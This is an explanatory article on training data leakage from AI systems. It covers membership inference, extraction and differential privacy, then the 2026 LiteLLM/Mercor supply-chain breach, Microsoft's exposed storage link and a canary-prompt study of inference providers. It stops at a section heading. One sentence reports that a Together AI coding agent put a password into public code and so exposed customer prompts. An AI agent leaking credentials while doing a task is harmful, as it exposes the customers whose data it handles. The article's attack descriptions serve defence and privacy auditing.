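# Training data leakage from machine learning systems: exposed endpoints, membership inference and memorisation

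## What counts as a training data leak, and how leaks are measured

Training data leakage is the escape of information about the records used to train a machine learning system. The records may be medical files, private messages or photographs, and the person who obtains them may be a thief, a contractor or an ordinary user of the finished system. Someone can copy the data from a system around the model, such as a storage server, or infer facts about the data by querying the model and studying its answers, without access to the original files.

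Statistical agencies have long faced the same two kinds of risk. The National Academies, in *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017), called them security threats and inferential disclosure, and warned that the risk of inferential disclosure remains even after an agency has removed every security threat.

### Inside a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs it on examples, called the training data, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in its outputs. A record in the training data is called a member, and any other record is a non-member.

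Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. Given a patient's details, its model returns a probability for each outcome, called its prediction confidence, perhaps 0.9 for "returns" and 0.1 for "does not". Training reduces an error called the loss, which is most commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A confidence of 0.9 in the correct answer means a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 means 0.69, and 0.01 means 4.6. Training directly lowers the loss on members, the records in the training data. It lowers the loss on non-members only as far as the patterns the model learned also hold for them. Most membership inference attacks exploit the resulting gap in loss.

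Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on a passage is the average, over its tokens, of the negative log of the probability the model assigned to each one. Passages from the training data tend to have a low loss, but so do commonplace sentences outside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

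### One record, from the clinic to the query

Few hospitals build all of this alone. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, described the usual arrangements in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Others keep the model on their own machines and sell access through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns answers. The customer may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, often private dataset. The customer may also attach a retrieval database, from which software fetches relevant documents to add to the question, or build an agent that operates other programs. Every place where the system connects to something else is called an integration point.

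Elena Marsh, an invented patient, is 52 and HIV-positive and spent a week in hospital in March with pneumonia. Once a nurse enters this into the records system, an insider with authorised access could sell it. Overnight the hospital exports the record to cloud storage, where a stolen password or an open link would expose it. The data team removes the names first, but the remaining details can sometimes still identify a patient. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's record in hospital data without names by matching his postal code, birth date and sex to the voter roll, as Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) recount in *Differential Privacy*.

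For training, an engineer copies the table to another server and loads software libraries written by strangers. A tampered library can read whatever the training program reads. After training, the hospital has to guard the parameters as well as the table, because the parameters may now carry traces of Elena's record. The hospital then deploys the model behind an endpoint and connects it to a retrieval database of doctors' notes. If the system quotes one of Elena's notes to the wrong person, the words came from the database, and the model need not have memorised anything. The doctors' questions can also expose data, since they may contain patient details and pass through outside companies on the way to the model.

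Finally, someone queries the model with Elena's details and reads its confidence score. Nobody has broken in, and the endpoint is working as the hospital intended. Encryption, access lists and separate storage partitions make copying harder but don't stop permitted queries.

One route can also lead to another. A thief who copies the parameter file doesn't get the patient table, but can then study the model's internals. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, distinguished black-box access, where the attacker only sends queries, from white-box access, where the attacker also sees the parameters and internal calculations. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can have white-box access without stealing them.

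### Membership, extraction and the missing attribute

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. Researchers define the task as a game, set out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data (a "member") or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and must say which kind of record it is. The simplest strategy is to answer "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is below some threshold.

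The attacker learns only whether someone's data was used in training, and what that reveals about the person depends on the dataset. If the hospital trained on all its patients, Elena's membership reveals that she was one of them, but if it trained only on people with HIV, membership reveals her diagnosis. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) accept that membership can reveal a trait shared by everyone in the dataset, but argue that it otherwise discloses little for certain. Unless the data cover a whole population, someone outside the dataset may match the same known details, so the person can plausibly deny being in it.

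In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to output text or images from its training data, for example by typing the opening of a discharge letter and letting the model continue. The attacker may start with no record at all. Extraction is possible because of memorisation, a model's storing of information specific to particular training examples, beyond what it would have learned without them. Formal measures of memorisation differ in, among other things, how exact a match they require, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. A language model also generates plausible letters that were not in its training data, so the attacker has to separate the real ones from the made-up ones. Carlini and colleagues noted that extraction attacks use membership inference for this sorting, which only works if it raises few false alarms.

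In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and tries to infer the missing field. Someone who knows Elena's age, postal code and March admission could query the model twice, once with "HIV-positive" and once with "HIV-negative", and choose the value that gives the model more confidence in her actual outcome.

An attacker trying to infer a sensitive attribute may guess correctly from general statistics, even if the model leaked nothing. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested this by comparing attacks with imputation, which fills in a missing field from the other fields. One test was to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital data, scored by the share of correct picks among the 100 most confident. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation without the model scored 0.62, a black-box attack 0.60 and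 a white-box attack 0.64. With only 50 records, the scores were 0.24, 0.33 and 0.50. In this test, access to the model helped mainly when the attacker had little other data.

### General facts and individual records

Whether that last result is a leak depends on whether the model revealed a record or a fact about the population. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains the difference with the example of a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. The National Academies similarly defined an individual privacy breach as one that could not have occurred if the person's data had been absent.

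The test for a leak compares what a model reveals when trained with a record to what it would reveal if trained without it. If the hospital's model has learned that people with HIV who catch pneumonia often return within a month, anyone who knows Elena's condition can predict her return. That prediction doesn't leak her record, because it would be the same if the hospital had left her out of the training data. But if the model completes a sentence with the date of her admission, that date almost certainly came from her record.

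Jayaraman and Evans also counted it as a privacy risk when a model's general knowledge lets someone guess a stranger's ethnicity or illness more accurately, even if the stranger's record was never in the training data. The harm is real, and they found that neither deleting vulnerable records nor training with differential privacy, a method defined below, removed it. Nissim and colleagues regard such inferences as largely unavoidable, since no one can stop other people from joining a study, and point out that the findings often benefit the people they describe. It seems best to keep the word "leak" for the extra information a model reveals because a person's own record was in its training data. A hospital that worries about the wider harm has to ask what its model should predict, and for whom.

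### How often an attack is right

Most membership attacks give each candidate record a score and label it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Researchers summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

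Average accuracy and AUC can hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues imagined two attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. The second is useless, but the first exposes some people completely, even though its AUC is barely above 0.5.

They found the reverse problem in practice. On a model that classifies small photographs, the simple loss threshold was right 60% of the time when half the candidates were members, which is better than guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. All its confident successes were in recognising non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and many later researchers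 do so.

Even that figure does not tell an attacker how far to trust a positive result, which also depends on how many candidates are members to begin with. If p is that share, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then the fraction of "member" verdicts that are correct, called precision, is

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Take an attack with a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and let it loose on a million candidates.

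| Members among 1,000,000 candidates | Members correctly flagged | Non-members wrongly flagged | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 | about 91% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | about 53% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 | about 1% |

The attack is the same in every row, but the last row includes so many non-members that the false positives far outnumber the ten members the attack correctly identifies.

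Jebreel and colleagues recomputed published results with this formula, assuming that 10% of candidates were members. They could show a precision of at least 95% for only 16 of 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset. Many of the experiments also used models that did far better on their training data than on new data, or that were too inaccurate to deploy. Jebreel and colleagues concluded that membership inference is a weak threat, and that defences against it can reduce accuracy by more than the protection justifies.

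That criticism is fair for much of the literature, but the 10% figure is an assumption about what the attacker knows. A colleague who remembers Elena's week in hospital starts with much better odds than a stranger picking names from a phone book. The better attacks also remain accurate after the correction. Carlini and colleagues trained reference models similar to the target, some with the record in question and some without it, to learn what loss to expect in each case. On the photographs, their attack found 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. By the formula, when it flagged a record as a member, it would be right more than 99% of the time if 10% of the candidates were members, and about 69% of the time if one in a thousand were. The attack required training between 32 and 256 additional models, which Jebreel and colleagues consider out of reach for most attackers.

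It also matters who the 2.2% are. Dwork and Roth (2014) observed in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that the outliers in a dataset may be precisely the people for whom privacy is most important.

### Differential privacy

An attack that fails shows only that one attack failed. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what any attack could achieve, and it turns the comparison between the two worlds into a formula. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, let K be a process with some randomness in it, such as a training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. In Dwork's definition, K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

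Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record makes no result more than e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0, the output contains no information about the data. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy but less accurate results. A looser version, "approximate" differential privacy, adds a small number δ to this limit on the result's probability. NIST interprets δ as the probability that information accidentally leaks despite the ε limit. It has to be tiny, because a process with a δ of one in a million could publish one randomly chosen record out of a million in full and still comply.

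The randomness usually comes from added noise. Nissim and colleagues imagine two professors who publish figures a month apart. In March, 202 of 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000; in April, 201 of 3,004 do. Anyone who knows which student left in between can work out that his family earns over $350,000. If noise had changed the published counts to 204 and then 199, subtracting them would have revealed almost nothing. Each further answer still reveals a little, and in the worst case the ε values add up. Developers can train a whole model under the same limit by adding noise to each adjustment of the parameters, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

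The definition also translates into error rates. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) states it as a limit on an attacker's false alarms and missed detections, which in the terms used above becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find more than about 0.27% of members. A similar bound in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) accounts for the share of candidates that are members. If half are members, at most about 73% of an attack's positive verdicts on this model can be correct.

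The guarantee does not cover theft of the patient table and, by design, does not protect general facts like Mary's cancer risk. Its strength also depends on the numbers chosen. NIST reports that the published ε for the 2020 US census was 19.61. On its own, that value would allow a factor of more than 300 million. Organisations accept such values because the mathematics assumes the worst case and a strict ε can ruin accuracy, but the real protection is then hard to know. Buyers also have trouble judging it, and NIST has issued separate guidelines on evaluating these guarantees. Its example is a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database.

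NIST therefore recommends auditing as well as proof. An auditor plants unique strings or artificial records in the training data, then measures how well an attack can detect them. The result gives a lower bound on ε. If an attack on a supposedly private model reliably reaches a true-positive rate of 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio of the two rates is ten to one. With a negligible δ, the true ε must then be at least about 2.3, even if the developer claimed a lower value.

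## The Mercor breach of 2026: training data stolen through a connecting library

Mercor is a San Francisco company that hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In late March 2026 an intruder got into its systems through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program send requests to more than a hundred language models through one interface. The intruder downloaded personal data about people who had signed up to work for Mercor. The files were copied directly, so the theft did not depend on any property of a trained model, such as what it had memorised.

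### How a compromised library collects keys

Each AI service has its own request format and issues its own access keys. LiteLLM translates between the formats, so a machine that runs it tends to hold keys to several services. Prompts also pass through LiteLLM, and the services that receive them may store them. In a company that makes training data, the same machine may also hold passwords for the databases and cloud storage that hold the data. Programs often keep such secrets in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any library the program loads can read all of them.

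In a supply-chain attack, an attacker who wants those keys can tamper with the library and wait for companies to install it. TeamPCP, the hacking group linked to this attack, first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically when building their software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explained how they think the tampered scanner gave the attackers access. Their build system was not set to install a fixed version of Trivy, and it ran the scanner in the same environment as every other build step. That environment held permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner could read and the attackers used to publish their own releases.

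Two such releases appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched each machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other servers. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explained that the code in the second release ran whenever any Python program started, even if that program did not use LiteLLM.

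PyPI blocked both releases after about 40 minutes, which was long enough for them to reach many machines because automated systems install packages around the clock. The Next Web reported that the library had 97 million downloads a month. That averages about 90,000 in 40 minutes, though many of those would have been of older, clean versions.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

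In early April Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. It gave more detail on 25 June, after an investigation. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the affected contractors, states that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information. In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said that it had nearly five million experts on its platform and that only "a very limited subset" had sensitive information affected. It reported no evidence of fraud, no loss of employee data and very limited effects on customers. It did not publish the number of people affected or the volume of data taken.

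The figure of four terabytes comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had Mercor's data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the gang had posted samples, which appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the material, though security researchers believed that TeamPCP had begun working with the gang. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but they can't show how much. The Record reported that the gang had claimed a smaller amount, hundreds of gigabytes.

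| Kind of data | Basis for the report |
|---|---|
| Candidate records, including résumés and Social Security numbers (211 GB) | Attackers' claims and court complaints |
| Recorded interviews and identity documents (about 3 TB) | Attackers' claims and court complaints |
| Source code and internal systems data (939 GB) | Attackers' claims and court complaints |
| Facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers | Lawsuits |
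| Customers' methods for selecting and labelling training data | Press reports of what may have been exposed |

The court complaints add little support for the three reported data sizes. Hausfeld, the law firm behind one complaint, wrote in *Mercor Data Breach* that the complaint cites public reporting for them. The Next Web, in turn, attributed the same sizes to court filings and the hackers' claims. None of these sources appears to have measured the data independently.

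The dispute over the number of people may be smaller than it looks. One lawsuit put it at more than 40,000, about 0.8% of five million, so both that figure and Mercor's phrase "a very limited subset" could be accurate. The small percentage is little comfort to someone whose passport scan and recorded face are in the files, because they can't change their face as they could a password.

Customers' instructions for choosing and labelling examples may contain no personal data, but they can show a competitor how a company trains its models. Mercor said that many customers do this work on their own platforms, which limited what its systems could expose.

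### Lawsuits, customers and a second attack

The first contractors sued in a California federal court on 1 April, and HR Dive counted at least four cases there that month. Within weeks there were at least seven class actions, according to the press report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported that some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' activity, shared their data with clients and used interview recordings to train AI systems without adequate disclosure. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. A Texas suit described by ComplianceHub.Wiki also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a compliance company, as defendants.

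Meta paused its work with Mercor and later said it had stopped working with the company. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In its June statement, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. By July, Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double the October figure, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

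In August the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock said that the March attack had collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar reported in *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* that Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, had tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

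On 21 October, an attacker published another malicious LiteLLM release. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced it to a key that the company had accidentally put in a public file in May. The team noticed and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. The attacker used it to enter an experimental system for running coding agents, and found an access token there belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The token gave the attacker control of every repository.

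*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that users downloaded this release about 49,000 times, and that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of its publication. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. By then, Australian police had charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign.

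Another supplier, the AI infrastructure company Fireworks, had a similar breach in October. Intruders took datasets and billing records after attacking an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

Microsoft had earlier exposed private files through a download link, with no malware or stolen password involved. Its AI researchers had published some image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from the company's cloud storage. In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found that the link also opened 38 terabytes of private files. Wiz reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that these included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys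 and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token. To make one, a user chooses which files the link opens, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. The user's browser then signs these choices with the storage account's master key. Anyone with the link can use it without logging in.

The link Microsoft's researchers shared covered the entire storage account, though they could have limited it to the model files. It also granted full control when read access would have been enough, so a stranger could have deleted or replaced files as well as copied them. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have swapped in a malicious model and reached everyone who downloaded it, much as the LiteLLM attackers reached that library's users. Wiz raised this as a possibility but did not report that anyone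 had done it.

Someone posted the link in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October, someone extended the expiry date to 2051.

Administrators had little chance of noticing the link. Because the signing happens on the user's own computer, Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no record of such links, and the storage account still looks private. According to Wiz, the only way to cancel a link of this type is to replace the master key, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its own scanner had found the link on GitHub but that the company had wrongly dismissed the result as a false alarm. It cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed.

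### Which controls would have helped

Differential privacy, which does not cover stolen files, would have changed nothing in either case. The controls that apply are ordinary ones.

Pinning, which means telling the installer exactly which version of a package to fetch instead of accepting the newest, could have stopped the LiteLLM attack at the first step. If LiteLLM's developers had pinned Trivy to a clean version, their build system would not have picked up the tampered one. Their customers could also have pinned LiteLLM. Those who ran its official packaged server, in which the developers had pinned the dependencies, escaped the March attack. Mercor has not explained how it installed a bad release, but LiteLLM lists the affected users as people who installed or upgraded during the attack and projects in which another package pulled in LiteLLM without a fixed version.

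A company that pins its dependencies and never updates them misses security fixes. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise, though it depends on somebody else finding the malware first. PyPI blocked the March releases within an hour and the October one within two hours, so a rule against installing releases less than a day old would have avoided all of them.

Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do after the malware has run. A security scanner does not need the passwords used to publish a product, and LiteLLM has since moved to separate the two. The same mistake recurred in a different form in October, when a system that only had to propose code changes held a token with the owner's full permissions. At Mercor, the intruder had access until 30 March, six days after the bad releases. If the intruder relied on keys taken on the first day, keys that expired after an hour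 would have ended that access sooner, though malware still running on a machine could have collected new ones. Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less. That is impractical for a public download page, where a read-only link to the model files would have been better.

Wiz advised keeping anything meant for outsiders in a separate storage account. Microsoft's careless link would then have exposed only files the company had already decided to publish. Outsiders could still have used it to tamper with the models, so narrow permissions are needed as well. The Mercor breach also offers some support for separation, if Mercor is right that customers who kept their projects on their own platforms lost little.

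Deletion is the only one of these controls that still helps when the others have failed. Microsoft said the backups were those of two former employees, and it could have erased them when those employees left. Interview recordings and identity documents make up nearly three-quarters of the data Lapsus$ claimed to hold from Mercor. Once a company has checked a passport, it can often keep a note of the result and delete the scan. Recordings are harder to delete if the company wants them for training or needs them to settle a dispute about someone's work. Mercor's published list of improvements includes auditing its dependencies, replacing keys regularly and monitoring its systems around the clock, but not reducing the amount of data it keeps.

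## Two million planted secrets: what AI services did with the prompts sent to them

People type source code, contracts, medical histories and passwords into AI services. A service that keeps these prompts can later train a model on them. In late 2025, the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude used conversations for training unless the user switched this off, while the same companies' business services generally did not.

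The arrangement is harder to follow when a program reaches a model through a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks policy changes, OpenRouter's July 2026 policy lets providers train on a customer's inputs unless the customer picks a provider that has promised not to.

OpenRouter offers customers two controls. Zero Data Retention, or ZDR, sends requests only to providers that do not store prompts and answers. The training opt-out avoids providers that may train on them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that if a customer uses only the training opt-out, their prompts can still go to a provider that stores them. Both controls also rely on providers keeping their promises, which a customer can't normally check.

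### One secret in each prompt

From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services and waited for someone to use the secrets. HD Moore, who led the work, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

The secrets described in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) included Amazon cloud keys, server passwords, web links and references to private code repositories. The cloud keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret went into one prompt, sent to one provider, so if someone used a key, the researchers could look up the prompt that contained it, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting.

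Dragos planted one key in a prompt on 21 October, and somebody first used it the next day. Nobody could have learned the key except from that prompt, so its use proves that the prompt leaked, but not which company leaked it. Prompts are encrypted as they travel between companies, but each company on the route decrypts them, so any of them could be the source. To narrow it down, the researchers had to compare secrets that had taken different routes. If the same visitor opens links sent to one developer's models through different routers, the developer is most likely the one reading the prompts.

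They also mapped the routes, with what Moore called "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines between two points on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the mapping worked. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router included the next system's error message in its own, so the message that came back showed the whole chain. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes they traced ran through a system they could not identify.

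### Theft at three hosting providers

Attackers broke into at least three hosting providers, starting in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Dragos had sent the provider with the largest breach a couple of hundred Amazon keys, one per request, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker got all of them.

The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this indicated the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies cautions that this is Dragos's interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is correct, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because the attacker had a copy before the provider could delete anything. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried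 the ZDR setting, and Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The attackers tried some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to create their own users so they could return. Secrets sent to two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, so a single attacker had probably broken into both. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This inference is reasonable because the same systems handled real and planted requests, and the attacker in the largest breach took every planted one.

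Dragos did not name the three providers, but several hosting companies have disclosed incidents that show how prompts can leak. Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly from four days in June and July. One of its AI coding agents then put a password for the collection into public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which would not have been there if the company had deleted the prompts after answering them. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider went on to test secrets found in the samples.

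NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that an intruder had exploited a flaw in the software that ran its models. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as a server processed them, including those in a confidential mode, so deleting the requests afterwards would not have helped.

### Resellers who logged the traffic

In an inference marketplace, sellers compete to handle customers' requests, and the lowest price wins. Dragos found sellers who collected prompts without a break-in, by offering the lowest prices and logging the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, on a Mac in France, took server passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand, then used the same machine to test several Amazon keys.

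Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's customers could not have known they were using a marketplace. Its operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Dragos did not name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter.

The logs can be worth more than any password in them. SOCRadar, another security company, describes a similar trade in which operators of resale services record every prompt and response. It says the records are used to find targets for fraud and as training data for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Dragos caught the resellers it investigated trying passwords, but has no evidence that they sold or trained on the data they collected.

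### A developer whose systems opened the links

Between July and October, a Chinese AI developer's scraper fetched the links planted in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the developer's models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", so these settings did not exempt requests. It also visited links in prompts sent to an American host that offered the same models. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that the visits came on a schedule, two or three days after a request.

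Dragos's post did not name the developer. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' confidential data even though they had opted out of storage, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) reported that the people or systems that opened the links had not been identified.

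MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier. It said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from ZDR requests. The company said it had disabled this on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the visits to the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

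Security software does open links to look for malware, so the explanation is plausible for the scheduled visits. Even if it is correct, those visits went against what customers had asked for, because a link is part of the prompt. Some private documents are also open to anyone who has the link, as Microsoft's exposed storage was.

Other evidence is harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, the link could instead have come from a log that stored only links, and staff looking into the complaint may have posted it.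 But a program on another cloud service also tried to copy private code repositories, and only those mentioned in prompts sent to this developer's models, which looks less like a malware check.

Chinese law gives foreign customers little protection. It forbids AI services from unlawfully keeping records that could identify a user, but the rule covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. The behaviour was not limited to Chinese companies. A search service has to open links to do its job, but one large American provider was still revisiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service, which is longer than the job requires.

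### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 are proven violations. No one has confirmed that the three providers it removed are the three that Dragos found to be breached.

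OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether providers pass requests on to others. Endpoints must pass validation before they regain ZDR status. This is better than relying on a provider's stated policy, though a provider that stores prompts and never acts on them would still pass a test based on planted secrets.

Customers can reduce the number of companies that see a prompt. Dragos recommends choosing the provider directly, avoiding reseller marketplaces and checking that a privacy setting changes where requests go. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer keeps prompts away from all these companies, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos considers this worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Leaving passwords and private links out of prompts is free, but this advice is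 less useful to a doctor or a lawyer, whose question may make no sense without the confidential details.

### What planted secrets cannot detect

A planted secret reveals a leak only if somebody uses it. A thief who copies a prompt but ignores the password in it leaves no trace, and neither does a provider that saves the prompt for training. The experiment's count of leaks is therefore a minimum. The experiment also could not show whether any company trained a model on the prompts. To test that, researchers would have to look for the secrets in the outputs of later models, much as they do when measuring memorisation.

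Some kinds of secret also give stronger evidence of misuse than others. Using a stolen Amazon key takes intent, but a visit to a link may come from an automatic scanner that no one monitors. Cloud keys are also unusually tempting because a thief can profit from them at once, so a hospital can't use these results to estimate how often anyone would exploit a prompt about a patient.

Dragos sells security products, and press accounts of the experiment mostly restate Moore's post. They also disagree on some details. The Hacker News wrote that the tracing found several hundred unidentified systems, while KBY Technologies and McDaniel wrote that several hundred routes contained an unidentified system. Better support for the findings comes from companies with reasons to play the problem down. Together AI acknowledged that the leaked samples contained planted credentials, MiniMax admitted opening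 links from ZDR requests, and OpenRouter stopped using three suppliers.

### Open storage and open endpoints

Stored prompts can also be found without planting secrets. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, which like OpenRouter gives customers access to many models, had left a cloud storage area open to the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) gives the total as 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher total.

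Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but they may well have been the most harmful part. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider copied anything. The mistake was similar to Microsoft's storage link, but this time the files included customers' conversations. A company offering access to other firms' models had little need to keep them.

Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning that anyone could reach them. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check at the web address itself.

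This is a count of open endpoints, many of which may expose no private data. An endpoint may serve a public demonstration or a freely available model, and a system without a login check at its address may still ask for a password further in. The danger is greater where the endpoint also gives access to stored conversations or a retrieval database. Even without those, anyone can query the model as often as the server allows, and if its developer trained it on private records, the answers may reveal whose records they were.

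## The first membership inference attacks on commercial prediction services

In 2016, researchers at Cornell Tech tested whether a model's answers alone could reveal which records it was trained on. They used prediction services that Google and Amazon sold to the public. Geneticists had faced the same problem eight years earlier with published averages rather than a model's answers.

### Finding one genome in a published average

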